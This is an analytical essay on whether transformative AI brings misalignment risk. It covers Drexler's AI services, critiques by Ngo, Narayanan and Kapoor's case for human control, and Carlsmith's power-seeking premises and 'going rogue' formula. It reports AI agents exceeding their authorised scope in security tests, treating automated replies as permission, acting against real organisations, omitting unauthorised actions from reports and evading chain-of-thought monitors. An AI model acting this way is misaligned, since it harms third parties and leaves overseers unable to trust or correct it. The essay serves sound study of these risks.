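Translating a text takes an AI a few seconds, but many of the things people most want from AI take years. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened a paper with the example of a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. That instruction does not rule out stealing resources, covering the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for tests.

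Drexler answers that nobody would develop cancer research as one task. It consists of modelling cells, inventing laboratory techniques, running experiments, comparing proposals, allocating money and treating patients, which require different skills and have different standards of success. AI could automate these activities separately and help coordinate them. Law and professional rules already require human oversight of experiments and clinical work, so a system that avoided oversight would be failing at the job. AI could also improve this oversight by describing the likely consequences of a research plan for people.

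Richard Ngo, who discussed the ideas with Drexler over several months, was not convinced that work can always be divided like this. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he gives the example of writing the comments themselves. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's position in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the idea and another would write the essay. Ngo accepts that a capable AI might have parts, but he doubts that it would be competitive if people had to specify, or even understand, what each part does, because training a whole system at once already tended to produce better results than human designs.

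Coordination is also a problem. If many bounded services carry out a large project together, something has to choose among them, combine their results and change the plan when one fails. Ngo thinks that such an overseer service would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability. It would probably also need arbitrarily long episodes, since it could not learn to carry out a complicated plan if each episode ended after the first step. If it had its own goals, it would already control the services it needed to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. The disagreement would then be about how well such an arrangement could compete with a single system.

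I think Drexler's answer is strong for medicine as it is now organised, because hospitals, funders and regulators already divide the work and people do most of the coordinating. It becomes weaker as people hand the coordinating over to AI, because a ten-year programme made up entirely of short tasks can still need someone, or something, to care about the overall result.

### General learning for narrow jobs

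Ngo also points out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If AI services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to build them once, in a single system, than in thousands of separate ones. A system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be even more useful, because nobody would have to retrain it. Ngo thinks such a system would no longer be much like a service.

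Alexander raises a similar worry about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. Humans manage these with common sense they picked up elsewhere. As he reads Drexler, some services will need wide knowledge and the ability to learn as they go, but they won't need to be agents. Alexander was unsure whether this was right. One way to produce such a system would be to let AIs train themselves in simulated worlds, which is a little like the process that produced humans and their drives. If this turned out to be easier than building a general reasoner without drives, agents might arrive early, perhaps without their designers noticing.

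Drexler expected researchers to continue this kind of training, because human-like skills are valuable and human-like learning may be the way to get them. But he argues that acquiring these skills doesn't give a system human goals, and that a system can learn through open-ended exploration and then do bounded work. He grants that this kind of learning carries its own risks.

He also has a fallback for a much worse case, where developers are about to create opaque, self-improving systems that nobody trusts. They could go back to saved copies of earlier versions and repeat the development with different data and more abstract problems, while heavily rewarding small size. The resulting system is meant to keep the general ability to learn but have no room for dangerous knowledge or hidden purposes. No experiment supports this proposal, and it relies on the ability to learn being separable from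 most of what a system has learnt. Language models give some reason to doubt this, since the ones that pick up new tasks most readily have also absorbed enormous quantities of text.

### What language models changed

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. By 2023 much more capable models were in wide use, and Drexler reassessed the report. He concluded that its abstract picture fitted quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

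Drexler had imagined a specialised system for each service, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He took this to show that general learning can support bounded work, since developers start with a general model and adapt it to a narrow role through further training or written instructions. The models had also gained their broad knowledge by predicting text, with little or no learning through action in real or simulated worlds. That is some evidence against Alexander's fear that the easiest way to build a general reasoner would be to breed agents, at least for the models of that time.

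Drexler's 2019 report had also argued that an AGI agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because one system would need so many abilities. He later accepted that language models, which do combine many abilities in one system, weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to develop them, though he still knew of no persuasive case that they would be more valuable or safer than services. He also noted that, in a way he had not foreseen, a language model may have no goals and still play the part of an AI that does. Depending on its instructions, it might pursue a small task or propose a plan for world conquest. He described this as far from reassuring, though he expected the main threat to come from people who were careless, malicious or hungry for power.

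Drexler was assessing his own work, and the concept of a service is broad enough to make a favorable assessment easy. If comprehensive services include everything that a general AI could do, and some services are agents, almost any successful AI product will fit. In 2019, Ngo worried that a fuzzy notion of "service" was replacing a fuzzy notion of AGI. He argued that the idea is informative about safety only if each service performs a specific task that people know about. Otherwise, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service. A model that will attempt nearly any task a user requests does not fit that stricter definition well.

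Drexler's more testable claims are that broad AI services will come before general agents and that the agents will add little. Language models partly support the first claim, since people were using them for translation and coding before anyone had made a reliable general agent from them. But the same model can be used for both services and agents. If turning a service into an agent takes mostly extra software and some further training, the time between them may be short, and people would have less time to make the preparations that Drexler's hopes for containing agents depend on.

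### Possible, likely and first

These arguments don't establish how likely a world of services is. Drexler extends existing trends, which may make his path more probable than any single alternative. But misalignment risk depends on how probable his path is compared with all the alternatives together, including those where a new training method produces agents early and those where services lead to agents within a few years.

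Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services would come first, and thought they might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, an AI could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually, and doubted that global coordination would stop people from building such agents.

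He also argued, with less confidence, that most technical safety research should concentrate on agents even if services come first. If agents pose a 50% risk of catastrophe, research that cuts the risk by a tenth removes five percentage points. If services pose a 5% risk, research that cuts it by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. The figures are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If agents posed a 20% risk, cutting it by a tenth would remove only two points, less than the research on services would.

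## The case that people can stay in charge of very capable AI

Drexler hoped that a transformed world could do without general-purpose agents, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a position that could hold even if such agents were common. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they allow that AI may be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but they reject treating it like a separate species. They see it as a tool that people can and should control, and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their sense of "tool" seems broader than Karnofsky's, since it would include a system that acts, provided that people control it. On this view, human direction blocks the misalignment argument whether or not the systems are agents.

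### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change the world). An AI might write flawless banking software and still be unable to move money until somebody gives it access to an account. People decide how much power to give a system, and they can give it less than it could use. Other fields already use similar limits. Security engineers give each program only the access its job requires, and electricians fit circuit breakers that cut the current regardless of what caused the fault.

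The two authors also expect badly behaved systems to fail early. They argue that if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with something more important. Carlsmith's worry about shallow tests applies here, because a system could behave well on small errands and still have objectives that cause trouble later.

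This argument lowers P(M|A,T), the chance of a misalignment catastrophe in a transformed world that contains strategic planners. It doesn't change P(A|T), the chance that a transformed world contains such planners. With the made-up figures from earlier, a tenfold cut in P(M|A,T) would lower the total risk for the person who expected planners from 6.3% to 0.63%, below the 1.4% for the person who expected mostly tools. People could still direct AI to bad ends, but that would be misuse rather than misalignment.

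Capability is easiest to distinguish from power in areas like protein design. The distinction is much less clear for hacking and persuasion, because a system good enough at breaking into computers can obtain access that nobody gave it. Much therefore depends on how well people can direct systems with these skills. Critics doubt that existing methods are enough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, calls it "deeply wrong" to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

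### Who directs a six-week job

Directing an AI system means setting its goal, choosing the plan, approving the steps, and being able to stop the system. A person can formally keep all four powers but lose most of them in practice.

Suppose a hospital group wants to move its appointment records from an old program to a new one. An engineer gives the job to an AI agent and expects it to take six weeks. The agent submits its work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that another person normally approves before they merge into the main program.

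The engineer sets the goal of moving every record without disrupting the clinics. In the second week, the agent finds thousands of records that contradict each other, and her instructions don't cover which to keep. It decides to keep the newer record in each case and writes automated tests that treat this rule as correct. From then on, it works towards passing those tests. The engineer's goal hasn't changed, but the agent has supplied part of the goal that guides the work.

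She also asked the agent for a plan at the start. It gave her one with reasons, and she agreed because nothing looked wrong and devising an alternative would have taken her several days. When a step fails, the agent revises the plan overnight. By the fourth week, she learns about the revisions from a summary.

In the first week, a reviewer reads all ten pull requests from an AI. By the fifth week there are sixty a day, so she approves most of them without comment. She then sets up a second AI to check them and show her only the doubtful ones, though every change still has an approval.

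She can stop the agent whenever she likes, but doing so would mean cancelling appointments, because half the clinics now depend on the new program, nobody has updated the old one for weeks, and only the agent has a full record of what remains to be done. She would also need a reason to stop, and most of what she knows about the work comes from the agent's own reports.

Nothing has gone wrong so far, and the agent may have done what she would have wanted. Managers also delegate to human staff without reading every document, and she could take back any part of the job if she spent enough time on it. But if the agent had a bad objective, she probably wouldn't find out until it caused visible damage.

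The same difficulty arises higher up in an organisation. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* considers a future where AI takes over most of a chief executive's decisions, and asks what would be left for human minds to do. A defender of human direction could answer that people would still set the goals and limits, but the hospital example shows that a goal can leave much undecided.

### How much people still check

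The best evidence on approval comes from software, because pull requests leave a record of who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Some of the increase reflects company-wide changes. When the researchers compared developers with their colleagues in the same months, they estimated that adopting AI and continuing to use it multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

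The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company also began to use AI review and automatic approval to get pull requests past the queue.

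Given the growth in volume, these percentages imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold, while the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. So people were reviewing more code, but a smaller share of what the company produced.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and the share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%. But these measures miss defects that take time to appear, and an approval without comments might follow a careful reading or none at all. Even before the target, when people wrote nearly all the code, only 39% of pull requests received a written comment, so approval was often brief already. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers regard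 the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry, and other companies may manage review differently.

Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, reviewers checked fewer than 30% of pull requests by the end of the study period, or about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. The rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before anyone was using agents, so part of the difference comes from who these people are and how they work.

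*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no outside review or comment. In both cases, maintainers may have read some of the code without leaving a record.

Human code review has also become the limit on how fast Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic believes it is on a path where people keep control of direction and 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do today. Nobody could read all of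 it, so people would have to direct it by setting goals well and checking a small sample.

It is harder to measure who chooses the plan than who approves the steps. Anthropic tried to measure something similar in September 2026 with an index of its own research. By that index, Claude "leads" 26% of the research under human supervision as of August, up from under 1% in February. This suggests that Claude is making more of the choices about how to do the research. But Anthropic rated itself, using its own models, and the figure doesn't measure how often a supervisor changed or rejected Claude's plan.

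### Agents that go beyond their instructions

A person who reads little of an agent's work has to rely on it to respect the limits it was given. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models did so in simulated security exercises, after switching off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

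Ambiguous instructions don't fully explain the results. After AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Here the approval step was only a formality, because no person made a decision.

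Customers use Astra with its safeguards on, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often it exceeds its instructions in ordinary use. Astra may also have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation, which was AISI's main reservation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives more favourable results, reporting that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less favourable findings by independent testers, which appear in the accompanying system card.

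*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that milder flags were almost equally common in both models. This would make sense if OpenAI had trained away the worst behaviour it could see without fixing the cause. AISI and OpenAI could both be right, since an attack outside the permitted scope may be a quick way to succeed in a security exercise but seldom helps with routine programming. But even if only one task in 10,000 went seriously wrong, a company whose agents completed a million tasks a month would have 100 cases a month to find.

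AISI also had a real incident during its own testing. It ran one security challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but nobody had told them explicitly how they could use it, and OpenAI reports that this lack of explicit instructions may have contributed. The programmer Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising given the open access and the disabled safeguards.

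Willison's reaction partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since people had chosen to give the agents that much power and could have chosen otherwise. But the incident also shows that choosing an agent's goal does little to determine how the agent will pursue it. According to AISI's account in IT Brief UK, the agent persistently pursued its assigned goal and explored routes that its operators had not anticipated.

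OpenAI found a similar problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September 2026, shortly before its planned release, because the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could carry on with a task without asking the user's permission. It had also become less prone to giving up before finishing a task, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the two were difficult to balance. Customers want an agent that works through obstacles, but some obstacles are restrictions that people have set.

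### Did people notice in time?

Defenders of human direction can reply that people noticed these failures and acted on them. AISI discovered Astra's attacks in a simulation, where they did no harm, and contained its own incident within about an hour of discovery. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and cancelled a planned launch, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes as rare for a major developer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, and that it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend largely this response, since people took power away from systems that had misused it, and the systems did not prevent them.

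The reply is strong evidence that developers can still stop their systems, but weaker evidence that they will know when to. A developer that stops a system within an hour of discovering a problem may still be acting long after the first unauthorised action. In July 2026, the software platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. In tests that month, AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat by taking actions outside the permitted scope. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often left it out of their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

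The model OpenAI did release still had problems reporting its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles in its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The known failures don't show how many others people missed, and OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra are limited by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested.

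Some of this uncertainty can be measured directly. A company could add deliberate faults to its pull requests and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught almost none and approved nearly everything, their approval would be a formality, even if a person had signed off on every change. To find out who chooses the plan, the company could record how often people pick something other than the system's recommendation, and ask them to explain the current plan without the system's help. To check the goal, an auditor could compare the original instruction with the standard the system worked to, such as the hospital agent's rule about newer records, and ask the engineer whether she would have agreed to that standard.

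Stopping is the easiest part to test, because a company can switch an agent off for a day without warning and see whether the work continues. If the hospital had to cancel appointments, the engineer would already have lost much of her ability to stop the agent, even though it had never resisted her.

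## Carlsmith's repair: requiring planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith's 2021 report is about systems that would resist being stopped, unlike the hospital's agent, which became hard to stop without resisting anyone. Carlsmith worked out what properties a system would need for a flaw in its objectives to lead to conflict with the people around it, rather than starting with the size of AI's effects. The report is the best-known attempt to supply the premises that the concept of "transformative AI" leaves out.

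### Harm that works against the clean-up

Carlsmith calls the damage from a plane crash or reactor meltdown passive, though it can be terrible. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to the danger he means because they copy themselves, but they can't anticipate their opponents' next moves. A misaligned AI that planned could copy itself before a shutdown, mislead the people monitoring it, or behave well until resistance became worth the risk. It could also change its plans in response to each countermeasure.

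A bad objective isn't enough to produce this kind of harm. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid. It is meant to supply two towns, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and may do serious harm, but the engineers can see that a town is dark, and the system does nothing to stop them from replacing it. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or fought attempts to remove it from the grid.

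Cases like this motivate Carlsmith's view that people would be likely to contain harm that doesn't involve power-seeking before it reached everyone. The view is only about what is likely, so it allows exceptions, such as harmful systems that people have come to depend on.

### The three conditions

Carlsmith calls the systems he worries about APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They meet three conditions:

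- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, at a high level of performance, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- Agentic planning: the system uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries those plans out.
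- Strategic awareness: the models behind its plans are accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Advanced capability makes power-seeking dangerous, since a program that sought power but was good only at draughts would be harmless. This condition is weaker than human-level intelligence because a system needs to excel at only some of the relevant tasks. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low, so it includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

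Arguments that an AI would seek power as a means to its goals apply only to systems that plan agentically, choosing actions for the sake of their results. A system that doesn't choose actions this way has no use for power as a means, however large its effects are.

Strategic awareness lets a system identify power as one means of achieving its goals. A planner that models only chemical reactions might find an excellent way to synthesize a molecule, but it couldn't plan to protect its laboratory's budget.

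### Which systems count

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. Its model covers only the board, though, so AlphaGo can't represent being switched off and lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith thought in 2021 that self-driving cars were probably similar. They plan routes and predict traffic, but their models didn't seem broad enough to cover questions about power.

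A thermostat doesn't plan, because it switches the heating on when the temperature falls without using a model of what the heating will do. People say it is "trying" to keep a room warm, which is one reason Carlsmith prefers to talk about planning. Forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't plan either, since they bring about predictable outcomes without using a model of them.

Like the tool that writes a trial protocol, a language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it chose the words to advance its own objective. But Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of parts that don't plan by themselves, so the model could still be part of a larger system that counts as one.

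Even a system that can only answer questions can meet Carlsmith's condition. Suppose a government asks an AI where to build power stations, and the AI chooses its answers so that its own data centre will receive more electricity. The AI has only given advice, but it has planned and has understood what gaining power would do for it. The condition depends on how a system selects its outputs, so it doesn't match Karnofsky's distinction between advising and acting.

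Carlsmith leaves other cases open. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complicated strategies over long periods, but he can't tell how far it represents the long-term consequences of those strategies. A language model like GPT-3 might plan internally while it produces text, even if the planning isn't visible in the text.

His test for such cases is whether a system is close enough to a planner that treating it as one predicts its behaviour. The system doesn't need an explicit formula for its objective, goals that last for years, or the ability to modify itself. It also doesn't need to plan all the time, just as people don't.

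### Six premises and a probability

Carlsmith's argument from these conditions has six premises, all about what will happen by 2070. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
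| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
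| This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the second premise a probability of 80%, mainly because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for much of what people want done. He also counts it as an incentive if such systems are the cheapest to make. If the cheapest tables were flammable, he would say there was an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would be willing to buy fire-resistant ones.

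The third premise compares the difficulty of building a system that would not seek power wrongly with the difficulty of building one that would but still looks attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power wrongly under any physically possible circumstances. But a developer may only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might do much to produce one. He was also unsure how often a system that would seek power wrongly would look attractive to deploy. Such a system could pass tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it.

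The fourth premise sets a threshold of $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected many smaller failures first that would give people a chance to respond, but he was pessimistic about international coordination and thought the least careful developers would go ahead anyway. Going from that level of damage to disempowering humanity is another very large step, and he gave it less than an even chance.

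In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. Raising the first three probabilities by just ten percentage points each and the next two by five roughly doubles the original result, to 10.1%. When he tried low and high values in the original report, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

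Long chains of premises can also distort an estimate. People are often reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. They may also fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier premises had come true. Carlsmith tried to compensate with a three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This isn't much of an independent check, because he made the numbers consistent with the longer version and admits that he was used to thinking about six premises.

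He considers the product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. For instance, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak, or a system that doesn't meet the three conditions might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### What the argument gains and what it leaves out

Carlsmith's argument is valid, because if all six premises are true, the catastrophe happens. The world of translation, design and forecasting tools showed that misalignment risk doesn't follow from transformative impact, but it isn't a countermodel to this argument. No deployed APS system seeks power in that world, so the fourth premise is false there.

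The argument is valid because its last three premises entail the conclusion. The first three give reasons for believing the fourth. Separating the premises helps people identify where they disagree. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel called the concept of an APS system "a large improvement" over "transformative AI" or "AGI", although he was less worried than Carlsmith and found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part. Thorstad (2026) also criticizes the instrumental convergence thesis in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

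The drawback is that the argument covers only some transformative AI. Of the four ways to develop a drug, it excludes the tool that ranks molecules, because that tool doesn't plan. It may also exclude the service that synthesises them, which may plan without any awareness of power. But the system that runs the whole programme under a research director could meet all three conditions, since none of them concerns who sets the goal. Human direction may make such a system safer, but the argument still applies to it.

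Carlsmith expected systems that don't meet his conditions to play a key role in the economy in any case. If the second premise is false, to which he gave a 20% chance, he wrote that they would be "basically the only game in town". His probabilities for the last four premises multiply to just under 10%, so someone who accepted all of his other figures but put the second premise at 20% would get a total of about 1.3%. The second premise differs slightly from P(A|T), the chance that a transformed world contains strategic planners, because it assumes that APS systems are feasible and concerns the incentives to build them. But most of the disagreement about tools and agents should now be about that premise. Carlsmith defends it mainly by arguing that planners are useful, and he can't rely on forecasts of AI's impact to support that argument.

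The argument also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, or in which misaligned systems do irreparable damage without seeking power. Carlsmith says he is examining one worry among several. A low risk estimate from his argument is therefore no reason to think transformative AI is safe overall.

### What the 2025 essay adds

A system could meet all three conditions and still have no reason to seize power. Carlsmith's original definition allowed planning to last for only a single task, so it could include one of Drexler's bounded services if the service were capable and aware enough. Such a service might understand that more computers are useful but have no time to get them. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a longer list of conditions for what he calls going rogue, which means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways.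 He thought he had previously left the connection between having goals and seeking power too vague.

Carlsmith begins with four conditions on a system's agency:

- It can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out.
- Its plans actually drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model may be able to plan and still produce its text in some other way.
- It is coherent enough to finish what it starts. Carlsmith's human comparison is someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't.
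- The plans it considers include going rogue. A system might understand how to gain power and never consider doing so, much as an employee may never have thought about embezzling.

The AI also has to care at least somewhat about causing outcomes in the world, and to care about them over a long enough period to acquire power and then use it.

Finally, going rogue has to be the better choice overall from the system's point of view. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

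One can turn this into a rough formula, although Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI would calculate so strictly. Let p be the chance of success, G the value of the power gained, I the system's aversion to what it would have to do to succeed, F the cost of failing, and S the value of continuing to behave. The system goes rogue if:

p × (G − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Suppose G is 10, I is 3, F is 6 and S is 2. With an even chance of success, the left side is 0.5, so the system behaves. If better opportunities raise its chance of success to 95%, with no change in its objectives, the left side rises to 6.35 and it goes rogue.

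This helps explain why older arguments could move so quickly from bad objectives to takeover. Carlsmith (2024) pointed out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that these arguments relied heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and by many routes. In the formula, p is then close to 1, so failure hardly matters, and the system can pick a route it has little aversion to. Without this assumption, the argument requires estimates of all the terms.

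In February 2025, Carlsmith thought existing AI agents already met several of the conditions, at least weakly: they could plan, their plans drove their behaviour, they were reasonably coherent and they cared about outcomes. He found it harder to judge whether they considered going rogue or looked far enough ahead. He expected future agents to meet the conditions on agency and motives, or something close to them, by default, but thought it was much less clear whether even superintelligent agents would meet the last condition.

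The longer list makes the argument more convincing for the systems it covers, but it covers fewer of them. It also gives developers more ways to reduce the danger, such as shortening a system's horizon, strengthening its aversion to deceit or making success less likely. Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a great deal of useful intellectual work from AI that isn't dangerous in this sense.

### Are the conditions too vague?

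Each of the three original conditions has an unclear boundary. "Significant power" could mean control of a company or of a continent. Systems can resemble planners and have strategic awareness to varying degrees. One professional forecaster who later estimated the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gave different forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness.

Carlsmith concedes much of this. He calls the standard for advanced capability imprecise, and lists muddy concepts around agency among the most likely ways his argument could mislead. He also warns against assuming that a task requires planning because humans plan when they do it. For example, in 2021 it was unclear whether the programs that wrote complex code or played StarCraft planned in his sense, though one might have expected those tasks to require it.

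Garfinkel raised a problem with the word "system". Thousands of people with different skills, along with a great deal of software, developed the International Space Station, so an AI that fully automated engineering might also be a large network of parts. He was also nervous about how much the report relied on a system's "objectives". Carlsmith agreed that his concepts may mislead when applied to large networks. He compared them to Google, which is in some sense an agent, but people would often predict its behavior badly if they thought of it as a very big human.

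Vague concepts can still be useful, and we can tell that a thermostat doesn't plan without a sharp definition of planning. Vagueness is a bigger problem when assigning probabilities to the premises. On a loose reading, APS systems are easy to build, which makes the first two premises more likely, but many of them are too weak to disempower anyone, which makes the later premises less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first two premises have a combined probability of 90% on a loose reading and 50% on a strict one, while the last four have 4% and 10%. The overall probability is then 3.6% on the loose reading and 5% on the strict one. Using the loose reading for the first two premises and the strict reading for the last four would give 9%, which neither reading supports.

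So the same reading has to apply throughout. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute a more precise definition, and he would prefer to define capability in terms of machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### How to check a 2026 system

To test for advanced capability, evaluators would have to compare a system with the best humans on a whole job. For example, they could give the system and a leading security team a week to break into the same network. The system would have to work without anyone correcting its mistakes, because Carlsmith requires something close to full automation. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could complete attacks on software in simulations. That shows real skill at one of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, but it isn't a comparison with the best human hackers. A system could also pass the test without being able to gain much power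 if everyone's defences had improved. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he had tied the condition to the world of 2021 to allow for this possibility.

Planning is easier to test by changing the situation than by reading what a system writes. Evaluators could block the route an agent normally takes and see whether it finds another way to the same result, then change the desired result and see whether its actions change too. They could also alter its written plan halfway through a task. If its behaviour stays the same, the written plan may not have been guiding its actions, though the agent might also have noticed the change and returned to its original plan. Repeating the test with different changes would help to distinguish these two explanations.

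To test for strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggests asking the system questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. A system with the relevant models could answer about as well as humans can. But it also has to use this knowledge when it plans. To test that, evaluators could set a long task that extra computing power would make easier, and provide a legitimate way to request some. The route should be legitimate because a system that refused a forbidden one might be aware but well behaved.

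The 2025 conditions need longer tests. Evaluators could test coherence by checking whether an agent is still following its plan after several days and a few interruptions. They can read its reasoning to learn whether it considers going rogue. In AISI's exercises, Astra's reasoning sometimes included a note that an action was out of scope before Astra took the action anyway. This is evidence that a 2026 system can consider an unauthorised option and choose it. It is much weaker evidence of interest in lasting power, since the attack was a way to complete the exercise. Reasoning that mentions no unauthorised actions would prove little, because models sometimes leave such actions out of what they write.

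The hardest condition to check is how far ahead a system looks. Evaluators could let an agent choose between doing better on its present task and gaining resources useful only after the task ends. An agent that repeatedly chose the resources, without being instructed to, would show the kind of patience that Carlsmith worries about. If an agent never did this, it might have a short horizon, or it might have recognised the test.

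## The case that unstoppable change is dangerous without any agency

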